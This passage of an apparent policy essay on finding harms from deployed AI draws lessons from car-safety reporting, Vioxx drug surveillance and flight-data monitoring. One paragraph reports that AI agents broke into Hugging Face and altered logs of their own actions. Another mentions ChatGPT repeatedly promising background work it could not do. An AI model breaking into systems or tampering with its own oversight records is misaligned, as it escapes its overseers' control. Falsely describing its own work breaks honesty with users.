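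*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), the audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that manufacturers had to sort problems into 24 broad codes, although an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. A faulty airbag part inside a seat could go under airbags, seats or the electrical system. When manufacturers asked which code to use, NHTSA's staff left the decision to them.

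NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it to check these reports. The head of its defects office said the agency relied on an "honor system". Staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid classifying an incident as a fire. One carmaker left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury. NHTSA had asked the company about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012 but took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014.

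Complaints from drivers were the office's main source of information, and about 330 arrived each working day in 2014. One employee, who spent half the day on other work, read them all and took seconds to decide whether to pass each one on. About 90 per cent went no further. The employee estimated that half to three-quarters of complaints named the wrong part, and that a quarter contained too little information to show whether there was a safety problem.

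The statistical analysis was weak too. The office ran several tests on the manufacturers' counts but had not worked out what results to expect if no car had a defect, so it could not tell a real trend from random variation. One test gave different results when staff repeated it on the same data, and managers did not see this as a problem.

The regulator, NHTSA, had held information on GM's ignition switch since 2003. That September, a Saturn Ion driver complained that the engine had shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. In 2005, GM filed a similar report from one of its employees under "Engine and Engine Cooling". It filed a 2007 bulletin about keys that turned by accident under "Steering", and another employee's report that year under "Electrical". Anyone who searched just one of these categories would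 have found only one of the four records.

Better codes would not have been enough, because the regulator also failed to act on evidence that was clear on a careful reading. In June 2007 GM gave it the Wisconsin trooper's report that linked the switch to the airbags. Two employees reviewed the report, but neither recorded the link. Officials later said they had been unsure when the airbags were supposed to inflate. In November 2007 the office considered investigating the airbag failures and decided against it without writing down why. The employee assigned to monitor the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over the task.

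A language model could now read all 330 complaints a day in full and compare each one with every earlier complaint, whatever its code. Mengesha and colleagues used a small, older model to judge whether AI incidents matched a description. Its answers matched those of human raters about as well as the raters' answers matched one another, although each topic had only three or four raters. Such a tool could have grouped the four ignition-switch documents. Someone would still have had to act on the result, and the tool could not have recovered the 1,700 missing claims.

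### What AI incident databases collect

The two best-known public collections of AI failures rely mainly on the news. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, mostly news articles, and its editors decide whether each one describes an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in 2026. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news coverage. It had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" (events that could plausibly lead to harm).

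These totals are hard to interpret. The OECD monitor groups articles published within four days of each other, so a story that returns to the news weeks later may count as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues started with 77 matches in this monitor and were left with only the three self-harm cases for 2025 after removing duplicates and general articles about the problem.

Human editors at the AI Incident Database link new articles to existing incidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) proposes speeding this up with software that ranks incidents by how closely their descriptions match the new article. This mostly groups accounts of the same event. To find a systematic flaw, analysts also need to connect different events with the same cause, such as two patients in different cities receiving the same bad advice. The database has a category for this,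 called a "variant", but it can only link events that reach it.

News coverage favours sudden, dramatic harms to people who can tell their story in English. A chatbot insulting a customer may well be reported as an incident. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes, which might never be reported. Refunds that are fifty cents short would probably go unreported too, and a slight rise in depression among a million users is hardly an event a journalist could report.

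### Why crashes per mile work better

Collisions involving automated vehicles can be used to check how well the news reflects actual incidents. California requires companies that test these vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these collisions with the automated-vehicle cases in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions in a month, while the database never had more than four.

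This sample barely followed the same trend, although even a small sample could have. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12 (1 would be a perfect match), and only 0.20 after allowing for delays in news coverage. Abraham and colleagues also used each source separately to assign each month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The two assignments matched in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

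They conclude that experts should judge which phase a harm has reached, much as public-health officials do in an epidemic, using incident counts as one piece of evidence. To demonstrate this, they read the database's reports and identified when the driverless taxi company Cruise started and stopped operating in California, both of which changed the number of crashes. This is a sensible use of the reports, but it was not a blind test because they had already analysed California's data.

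Mengesha and colleagues use a more mechanical method, which turns comparisons like the one they made for chatbots and self-harm into a classification. They call a harm "escalating" if its rate per use is rising while use holds steady or grows, and "mitigating" if use is growing but the rate is not rising. They don't classify a harm if the data are too poor. They left AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies and deepfake scams unclassified for this reason, partly because nobody knows how many attacks fail.

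For automated vehicles they had much better data. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Reported crashes involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but they estimate that mileage rose faster, from about 57 million miles to about 187 million. The crash rate therefore fell from around 9.4 per million miles to around 5.4. The mileage is less certain than the crash count, because they extrapolated it from company and industry announcements, but only a large error would reverse the result.

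Crash reports work because a crash is hard to miss and the company has to report it whether or not anyone blames the software. Mileage provides a denominator, which drug databases lack, so crash rates can be calculated. But an overall crash rate can hide a specific fault. If a software update made the cars worse at noticing cyclists but better at everything else, the rate might still fall. Finding that fault would take details of each crash and of the software that was running.

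Developers know how many conversations their chatbots have, so they could calculate a rate of failures per million conversations. This rate would be most useful for failures that are visible in the conversation itself, such as encouraging self-harm, because developers' records don't necessarily show that a recommended dose later injured someone.

### What an AI report needs to record

Existing forms for reporting AI incidents collect different information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. The European Commission's form focuses on identifying the product, including its software version. The OECD's form collects more detail about how people were using the system, how independently it acted and whether several systems were involved. The form from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown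 University, also requests technical documents about the model. Sidhu and colleagues attribute these differences to a disagreement about whether a report should explain the cause of a failure or only show that it needs investigating.

Finding a pattern requires less than a full explanation. Besides what went wrong and what harm it did, a report should include:

- the exact version of the underlying model, with the date and time;
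- the settings, including the deployer's instructions to the model and the tools and stored information it could use;
- a reference number for the log of what the system did.

Investigators can use the model version as they used the factory code on Firestone's tyres, to see where failures are concentrated. Suppose 40 people report dangerous doses, and 30 of them used a version that handled a quarter of all conversations. That version's rate of reports is nine times that of the other versions. This works only if the version number changes whenever the model does. Ray DeGiorgio changed a part at GM without changing its number, which misled the company's engineers for years. A developer that updates a model under the same name could cause the same confusion.

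The report has to name the underlying model because many deployers may build products on it. A retailer's refund agent and a bank's help desk could share a flaw without anyone realising that they use the same model. If a database listed them as unrelated products, reports about each would also help to mask the other's signal.

Comparing reports from different deployments helps to show whether the fault lies in the model or in how a deployer has set it up. If an agent underpays customers at only one of the hundred shops that use it, that shop's instructions are more likely to be the cause than the model.

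A log reference lets an investigator go back to the original conversation, so a report first filed under the wrong category does less damage than it did at NHTSA. It also keeps private conversations out of the shared database. But the deployer or developer would have to keep the log, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that stored user data is a privacy risk even after companies remove names.

Most users don't know which version they are talking to, and a customer whose refund is too small may not know that AI was involved. The software should therefore add these details automatically when someone reports a problem. Automatic monitoring can't replace such reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of the incidents.

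Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. For finding patterns, it seems best to record every occurrence and link the records, because a single entry for "refund errors" would look the same after ten cases as after ten million.

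## Measuring harm that nobody reports

Reports cover only harms that somebody noticed and blamed on a product, so they tend to miss flaws that raise the risk of a harm or cause small losses. Active surveillance doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the product. Analysts count a harm in the records of a whole population and compare people who used the product with people who used it less or not at all.

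Asking people about harm can uncover far more of it than waiting for reports. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) examined eye drops made by the researchers' own employer. Over five and a half years, the company received spontaneous reports of 75 reactions to a glaucoma drop, for about 195 million daily doses sold. When it phoned 246 patients in Peru three times over 60 days, it recorded 94 reactions, more than 16,000 times as many per dose. All 94 were mild, mostly eye irritation, and people report serious reactions more readily. But AI flaws that cause small losses are more like the mild reactions than the serious ones.

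### The heart attacks nobody blamed on Vioxx

Merck began selling rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, under the name Vioxx in May 1999. More than 80 million people took the drug before Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Many people with arthritis are at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one would sooner suspect smoking or high blood pressure than a painkiller. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues searched the World Health Organization's database and found no report linking the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib to a heart attack until late 2003 (*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, 2018). The statistical signal appeared in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports, and 93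 per cent of them concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal but that people connected to the drug only after the publicity.

American reports may have given an earlier hint. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* (Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues, 2017) found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of the reactions reported for rofecoxib from 1999 onwards. But it appears to have sorted reports by the date of the illness, so some of the early cases could have been reported years later. It also found that lawyers sent in many more reports once a trial had drawn attention to the risk. Even an early signal could not have shown how many extra heart attacks the drug was causing.

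Merck's own trials had produced better evidence. David Graham, who worked on drug safety at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a Senate committee that in one trial, completed before the drug was approved, people taking a low dose had nearly seven times the risk of a heart attack (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). In 2000 a larger trial called VIGOR compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. According to Public Citizen's *Petition to Withdraw Celecoxib & Valdecoxib*, 0.4 per cent of the rofecoxib group had a heart attack, against 0.1 per cent of the naproxen group.

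But VIGOR had no placebo group, so the gap could mean either that rofecoxib was harming the heart or that naproxen was protecting it. Merck chose the second explanation. In April 2002 the FDA added heart attack information to the label, which, according to Graham, did nothing to reduce prescriptions of the high dose. APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel, settled the question. Heart attacks and strokes affected 3.5 per cent of patients on rofecoxib and 1.9 per cent of those on the placebo, or 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients.

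Graham had worried since 2000 that even a small increase in risk could harm tens of thousands of people, because millions took Vioxx and heart attacks are common. He and the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente spent nearly three years examining Kaiser's patient records. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that the study covered 1.39 million patients, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx. Vioxx users had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death at high doses, and 1.5 times the risk at low doses, compared with users of a rival drug, celecoxib.

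Graham estimated from these figures that there were nearly 28,000 extra cases in the United States. Using the risks from the VIGOR and APPROVe trials instead, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000, and he thought 30 to 40 per cent of those people had died. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that his superior at the FDA disputed the estimates at the hearing. The Lancet later published an upper figure of 140,000, according to FDAnews' *Up To 140,000 Serious Vioxx Cases Found by Controversial Graham Study*. The estimate of 28,000 may well be too low, because the comparison leaves out any risk that celecoxib shared with rofecoxib. But the higher estimates assume that ordinary patients faced the same risk as people in the trials, who may have taken higher doses or taken the drug for longer.

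### How soon patient records would have shown the risk

Patadia and colleagues also looked at the medical records of about 30 million people in four European countries. By the third quarter of 2000, patients taking rofecoxib were having heart attacks at 4.5 times the rate of people not taking it. The method did not adjust for other differences between the groups, so bias could explain some of the gap. The ratio later settled at around 2.

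*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) was a more careful attempt. It used British family doctors' records from 1999 to 2004 to find 3,218 rofecoxib users who had suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure, and analysed these cases in two ways.

The first, a nested case-control study, matched the cases with 10,745 people of the same age and sex, at the same doctor's practice, who had also taken rofecoxib but had not fallen ill by that date. Among the cases, 42 per cent had a prescription from the previous three months, compared with 37 per cent of the others. After adjusting for smoking, weight and other illnesses, current users had an 18 per cent higher risk than people who had stopped more than six months earlier.

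The second was a case-crossover study, in which each patient serves as their own comparison. This design removes the effect of anything about a patient that stays the same, such as their genes. In the three months before they fell ill, 42 per cent of patients had been taking rofecoxib, compared with 29 per cent in earlier three-month periods, which implied an 83 per cent higher risk.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues then repeated both analyses using only the data that would have existed at the end of each of the first five years after the drug's launch. The case-crossover study showed the risk after two years and the case-control study after three. Their conclusion emphasises the two-year result, which needs some caution because prescriptions were rising quickly at first, so any patient was more likely to be taking the drug later than earlier, whether or not it did harm. This probably helps explain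 why the two-year estimate was a nearly fourfold risk, far above the final figure. Three years is the safer answer for Britain, though a Danish study they cite found the link after 1.5 years with one method and 3.5 with another.

Even a three-year wait would have ended in May 2002, more than two years before the withdrawal. All these researchers already knew which drug and illness to examine. A system that checked thousands of combinations of drug and illness would need stronger evidence before raising an alarm, or it would raise far too many false alarms.

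*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* recommends health-care databases over spontaneous reports for harms that are already common, such as heart disease and cancer.

### Systems that watch all the time

The FDA launched a system called Sentinel in 2008 to search health records for this kind of harm. Insurers and health-care providers keep their own data but arrange it in a common format, so each can run the same program from the FDA and send back mainly totals. By 2016 the system covered 178 million people, according to Patadia and colleagues.

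Sentinel has been most useful for checking suspected harms. After a new blood thinner, dabigatran, went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. An analysis with Sentinel's pilot version found that patients starting dabigatran bled no more often than those starting warfarin, the older treatment. Doctors had probably been more likely to report bleeding when the drug was new. In an early assessment, The Scientist noted that the pilot had tracked only harms that somebody already suspected.

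The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC set up in 1990, is much smaller but faster. It links vaccination and medical records at a group of health-care organisations, and analysts can check selected illnesses every week for new vaccines. In 2008 analysts used it to find that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about one more fever-related seizure for every 2,300 toddlers than two separate injections did. Such seizures are common at that age, so a parent or doctor would have had little reason to blame the choice of vaccine.

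It can also raise false alarms. In January 2023 American officials announced a possible link between Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster and strokes in older people, but other large databases did not show one. It also covers only a few per cent of Americans, too few to detect the rarest harms. It would probably have contained none of the six cases that led officials to pause the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

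Airlines' flight monitoring is closer to what an AI developer could do. A recorder on the aircraft stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls. After each flight, software checks these for breaches of set limits, such as a steep descent near the ground, whether or not the pilots noticed anything wrong. Analysts can then see whether the same breach keeps happening at one airport or on one type of aircraft. International standards require airlines to do this for large aeroplanes, though the American programme is voluntary. Often only one trusted person, sometimes from the pilots' union, can identify the crew.

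A crash in 2014 shows what can happen when nobody looks at the recordings. A private jet failed to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, because its crew had left the flight controls locked, and all seven people on board died. A routine test of the controls would have revealed the problem. The recorder showed that the same pilots had skipped the complete test before 98 per cent of their previous 175 take-offs. A business-aviation association then examined about 144,000 flights by other operators and found no complete test on nearly 18 per cent of them.

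Flight data show what an aircraft did but often not why, so pilots' reports remain useful. A recorder could show that TWA Flight 514 descended too early near Dulles, but not that its crew had misunderstood their clearance.

### How many people a comparison needs

The imaginary assistant with 100 million users raised the yearly risk of depression from 1 per cent to 1.05 per cent. To detect this, an analyst could compare users of the flawed assistant with similar people who don't use it. The number needed in each group is approximately:

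n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, 0.01 and 0.0105. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The formula gives about 640,000 people in each group. One group would have about 6,400 cases and the other 6,720. Chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by a little over 100, so a gap of 320 would be just large enough to stand out.

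The same formula gives very different answers for other harms:

| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.9% against 3.5%, as in the APPROVe trial | 1,600 |
| 8% against 8.2% in a year, as with the companion chatbot | 290,000 |
| 1% against 1.05% in a year | 640,000 |
| The same yearly risks, measured over only one month | 7.7 million |

The last row assumes that cases are spread evenly over the year and that the flaw takes effect immediately. The row matters because developers replace models often and may not have a year to wait.

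Hardly anyone except the developer knows, for each of more than a million people, how much they use an assistant and which version they use. But outsiders could study fewer people if they measured mood on a scale instead of counting diagnoses. Suppose the flaw makes everyone slightly gloomier, and scores on a questionnaire follow a bell curve. The shift that raises severe cases from 1 per cent to 1.05 per cent would show up in the average score with about 47,000 people in each group. If instead the flaw made a few people severely ill and did not affect anyone else, the average would barely move and this method would fail.

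Small-loss flaws are far easier to measure with access to the accounts. Suppose an auditor recalculates a random sample of refunds, and ordinary mistakes in either direction have a standard deviation of $5. About 800 refunds would be enough to detect an average shortfall of 50 cents, using the formula for a single average, (2.8 × 5 / 0.5)². The retailer can run this check even if no customer has noticed the shortfall.

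### Making the comparison fair

A large sample does not remove confounding, a difference between the groups that would produce more harm in one of them anyway. Suppose 2 per cent of people who live alone become depressed in a year, and 0.8 per cent of everyone else. If 21 per cent of the assistant's users live alone, compared with 17 per cent of non-users, the users' rate will be about 1.05 per cent and the non-users' about 1 per cent even if the assistant is harmless. With 100 million people in each group, it would look extremely certain that the assistant was causing depression, when the difference came from how many people in each group live alone.

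Population trends have the same weakness. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5 per cent while rofecoxib was on sale, and that they rose and fell with prescriptions for rofecoxib and celecoxib. Stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not follow this pattern, which strengthens the case against the drugs. But doctors also began using a more sensitive blood test for heart attacks in those years, which would have increased diagnoses.

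For AI, the most obvious comparison is between heavy and light users. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to be lonelier. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text or voice and to discuss different kinds of topic, but participants chose how long to talk. ChatGPT could therefore have made people lonelier, or lonely people could have talked to it more. A case-crossover study of chatbot users would have the same problem, because people who are becoming depressed may start to use the chatbot more before they are diagnosed.

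A staged release can solve this problem. The developer gives a new version to some users first and leaves the rest on the old one. If it chooses the users at random, the groups should be alike in everything except the version. One per cent of the assistant's users would be a million people, more than enough to detect the extra depression over a year. But the developer would have to keep a comparison group on the old version for the whole year, denying those users any improvements, including safety fixes.

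Comparing two versions of an assistant also hides any flaw they share. The VIGOR trial had the same problem because it compared rofecoxib with naproxen rather than a placebo. To detect a shared flaw, researchers would need to include a group that doesn't use the assistant or ask some users to stop for a while, as Meta did in Project Mercury.

### What developers have found in their logs

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users fell into both groups. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

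OpenAI warned that these numbers depend heavily on how it detects such conversations. Among 100,000 users, 0.15 per cent is 150 people. If the detection software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, it would add about 100 false cases. Even clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in these areas agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The numbers also don't measure what ChatGPT contributed, because many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot.

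OpenAI also reported that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers by 65 per cent in conversations about suicide and self-harm. This figure is more informative about the product because it measures ChatGPT's answers. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the measurement and published the result. It did not give the rate before or after the update.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined how often conversations with Claude could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. It covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The team used Clio, a tool in which language models sort conversations so that researchers see only summaries of groups of similar ones. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest for these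 risks, from "none" to "severe".

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming their belief that the government was following them. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so ratings this close could still be substantially wrong.

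Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, so a button for reporting bad answers would miss many of these conversations and might even make them look like successes. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe problems seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed or the people giving feedback had.

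Logs can also contain clues that users give unintentionally. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one of them, it kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. This method could help find small-loss flaws that irritate users, but it would miss those that users don't notice, such as a refund that is less than they are owed.

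A developer can estimate some failure rates before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having the new model write another. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to study several models, and for one of them it recorded in advance predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across the models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by much more. The method could not measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so it would be unlikely to find a dangerous answer about one uncommon pair of drugs.

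None of these methods shows what happened to the user afterwards. Sharma and colleagues did find signs in 0.048 per cent of conversations that the user had acted on a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent that the user regretted sending a message Claude had written. They treat these as minimum figures because people who regret following advice may never return to mention it. In the logs, someone who stops using a chatbot because they are in hospital looks the same as someone who has switched to a rival.

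*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 19 sets of conversations that users or their relatives had shared because they believed a chatbot had done psychological harm. The conversations provided long histories of people who were known to have suffered, but 19 volunteers can't show how common the problem is. Measuring a raised risk requires linking usage records to medical records or surveys for a very large number of people, as Sentinel does for drugs.

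### Who should do the looking

The developer is in the best position to look, but it may not like what it finds. A public agency can have a similar conflict of interest. Graham testified that the FDA office that had approved Vioxx was also responsible for acting against it, and that managers had pressed him to change his conclusions. He said one of them called his study "a scientific rumor" eight days before the drug was withdrawn. He was describing his own dispute with his employer, but the same problem arises whenever officials are asked to find fault with their own decisions.

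Outside researchers don't have this conflict, and with the right data they can find flaws that others have missed. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published a study of software that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. They obtained the software's scores and the medical records for nearly 50,000 patients at a large hospital that used it. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The software predicted what a patient would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the gap would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

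No patient could have reported this, because none of them could see anyone else's score. The researchers did not need the developer's permission, because the deployer had the data, including what later happened to each patient. The developer then confirmed the result in its own records of 3.7 million people and worked with the researchers to reduce the bias. A hospital that uses an AI system today or a retailer with a refund agent could let researchers do the same kind of check.

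Chatbot users mostly deal directly with the developer, so there is often no intermediary, such as a hospital, to ask about harm. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested public conversations as a substitute. They gave newer OpenAI models 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers had contributed in 2023 and 2024, and compared the rate of bad behaviour with the rate in real use. The estimates were typically within a factor of three of the real rate, but far worse for behaviour connected with AI agents, which the old conversations hardly covered. An outsider could use this method to notice that a model often lies about its work, but not to measure a 5 per cent increase in any behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, acknowledge that the most informative data are often available only to developers.

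The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers access to internal data for studying "systemic risks", which include harm to mental health. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger trade secrets or security. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

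But this right covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates it, or its search function, as one of these services. The AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, but it gives researchers no similar right to usage data.

Copying Sentinel may be the most practical arrangement. Developers would keep their logs in a common format, a regulator would choose the questions and check how developers answered them, and researchers could propose questions too. If all developers ran the same analysis, the results would also show whether several assistants shared a flaw. The regulator would need staff who can tell a real difference from random variation, which the American car-safety regulator lacked. The people who look for harm should not be the ones who approved the product.

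### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and users who expect a government agency to read their messages may stop asking for help. This is a good reason not to build a central archive of conversations.

To measure a raised risk, an analyst needs to know which version each person used, how much they used it, whether they became ill, and a few facts such as their age, but doesn't need the text of their conversations. As with Sentinel, whoever holds the individual records could keep them and share only totals, withholding very small ones so that nobody can work out who is in them. Connecting a chatbot account to a medical record is still intrusive, so it would be better to ask people first. Those who agreed might differ from those who refused, but a developer could still compare versions fairly by randomly assigning them among the volunteers.

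Studying how a chatbot behaves is harder without reading any conversations, because someone has to check whether the software is classifying them correctly. Sharma and colleagues showed no raw conversations in their paper and viewed none without permission. Privacy restrictions also limited them to examining one conversation at a time, so they could not follow a person whose beliefs changed over several months. A panel of users who agreed to share their whole chat history and answer occasional questions about their health would fill part of that gap, though it would have to be very large to detect a small increase in a common illness.

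## Obtaining the developer's records and establishing the cause

Reports and usage data can show that an AI system is probably doing harm, but they rarely show why. To find out, somebody has to save the evidence, get the developer to hand it over, reproduce the fault, establish its cause and publish the result. In the United States, much of this happens through discovery, but only after somebody sues, so investigators need another way to get the same records when nobody does.

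### Saving the evidence

In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time, so it recorded over the audio of the accident. Boeing's security cameras had also recorded over their footage of the factory work in which staff left out the panel's bolts.

Evidence about AI can disappear in the same way. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping an agent's activity logs, its system documentation and details of the tools it used. Without these, investigators may be unable to tell whether the fault came from the model's training, something the agent read, or a misunderstanding of the user's request.

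Companies have to keep relevant records once they can foresee a lawsuit. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including staff complaints about safeguards. They warned that courts could penalise the company for losing any of it (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). But this duty starts only when somebody suspects a problem. A rare flaw might take years to produce enough reports to arouse suspicion, and the record of the first conversation it affected could be long gone by then.

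GovAI therefore wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. Requiring them to keep everything would be a bad rule because of the risk to users' privacy. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring a training run does. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep even the ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and the company fought the order on privacy grounds until it ended that September.

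A more sensible policy would be to keep old model versions and their settings for many years, since they reveal little about users, and to delete conversations sooner unless someone reports a problem. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, so storage is not an obstacle. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

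Developers also have to keep the records where the model can't alter them. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in the Hugging Face incident altered some logs of their own actions, although investigators saw no successful change to the original transcripts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has since argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

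### Demands from attorneys general

A state attorney general can demand a company's documents under consumer protection law without waiting for an injured customer to sue. TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety* reports that 42 of them subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026. They wanted records on how the company keeps users engaged, how it handles health data and how it affects minors and older people, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). Such records could help expose a raised-risk flaw, for example if a developer's own tests had shown that a chatbot's flattery kept lonely people talking longer.

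More demands for records followed the Hugging Face incident. Alabama subpoenaed all potentially relevant documents, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (CBS News) reports that California's attorney general did the same, even though state officials had said the incident fell below the threshold for compulsory reporting. Delaware followed, a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

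Senators of both parties also asked OpenAI for information, as ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported. One of them, Josh Hawley, gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). A senator's letter has no legal force unless a committee backs it with a subpoena.

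Attorneys general can investigate flaws that no private lawyer would take on, but they are law enforcers, not neutral investigators. In its press release, Alabama accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" in the same sentence that announced the demand for evidence. The evidence attorneys general collect usually stays confidential unless they sue, and a state office may not have the specialists needed to understand it.

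### Europe's new rules on evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless, and so is a company that supplied a defective component, such as the model inside another company's chatbot.

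Most courts in continental Europe have had nothing like American discovery. Under the directive, injured people who show that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose its records, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

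Someone injured by a chatbot's advice about a dose could benefit, but the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so courts will have to decide whether the bad advice is a defect in software or just wrong information. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as refunds that are fifty cents short. It does cover medically recognised psychological harm, including depression. But for each user who became ill, the chance that the companion chatbot was the cause was only 2.4 per cent, so without other evidence they could not show that the link was likely.

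Jacob and Shapira's argument about strict liability applies here too. Because a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, a company can more easily argue that its internal emails are irrelevant.

### How Horizon's faults came out

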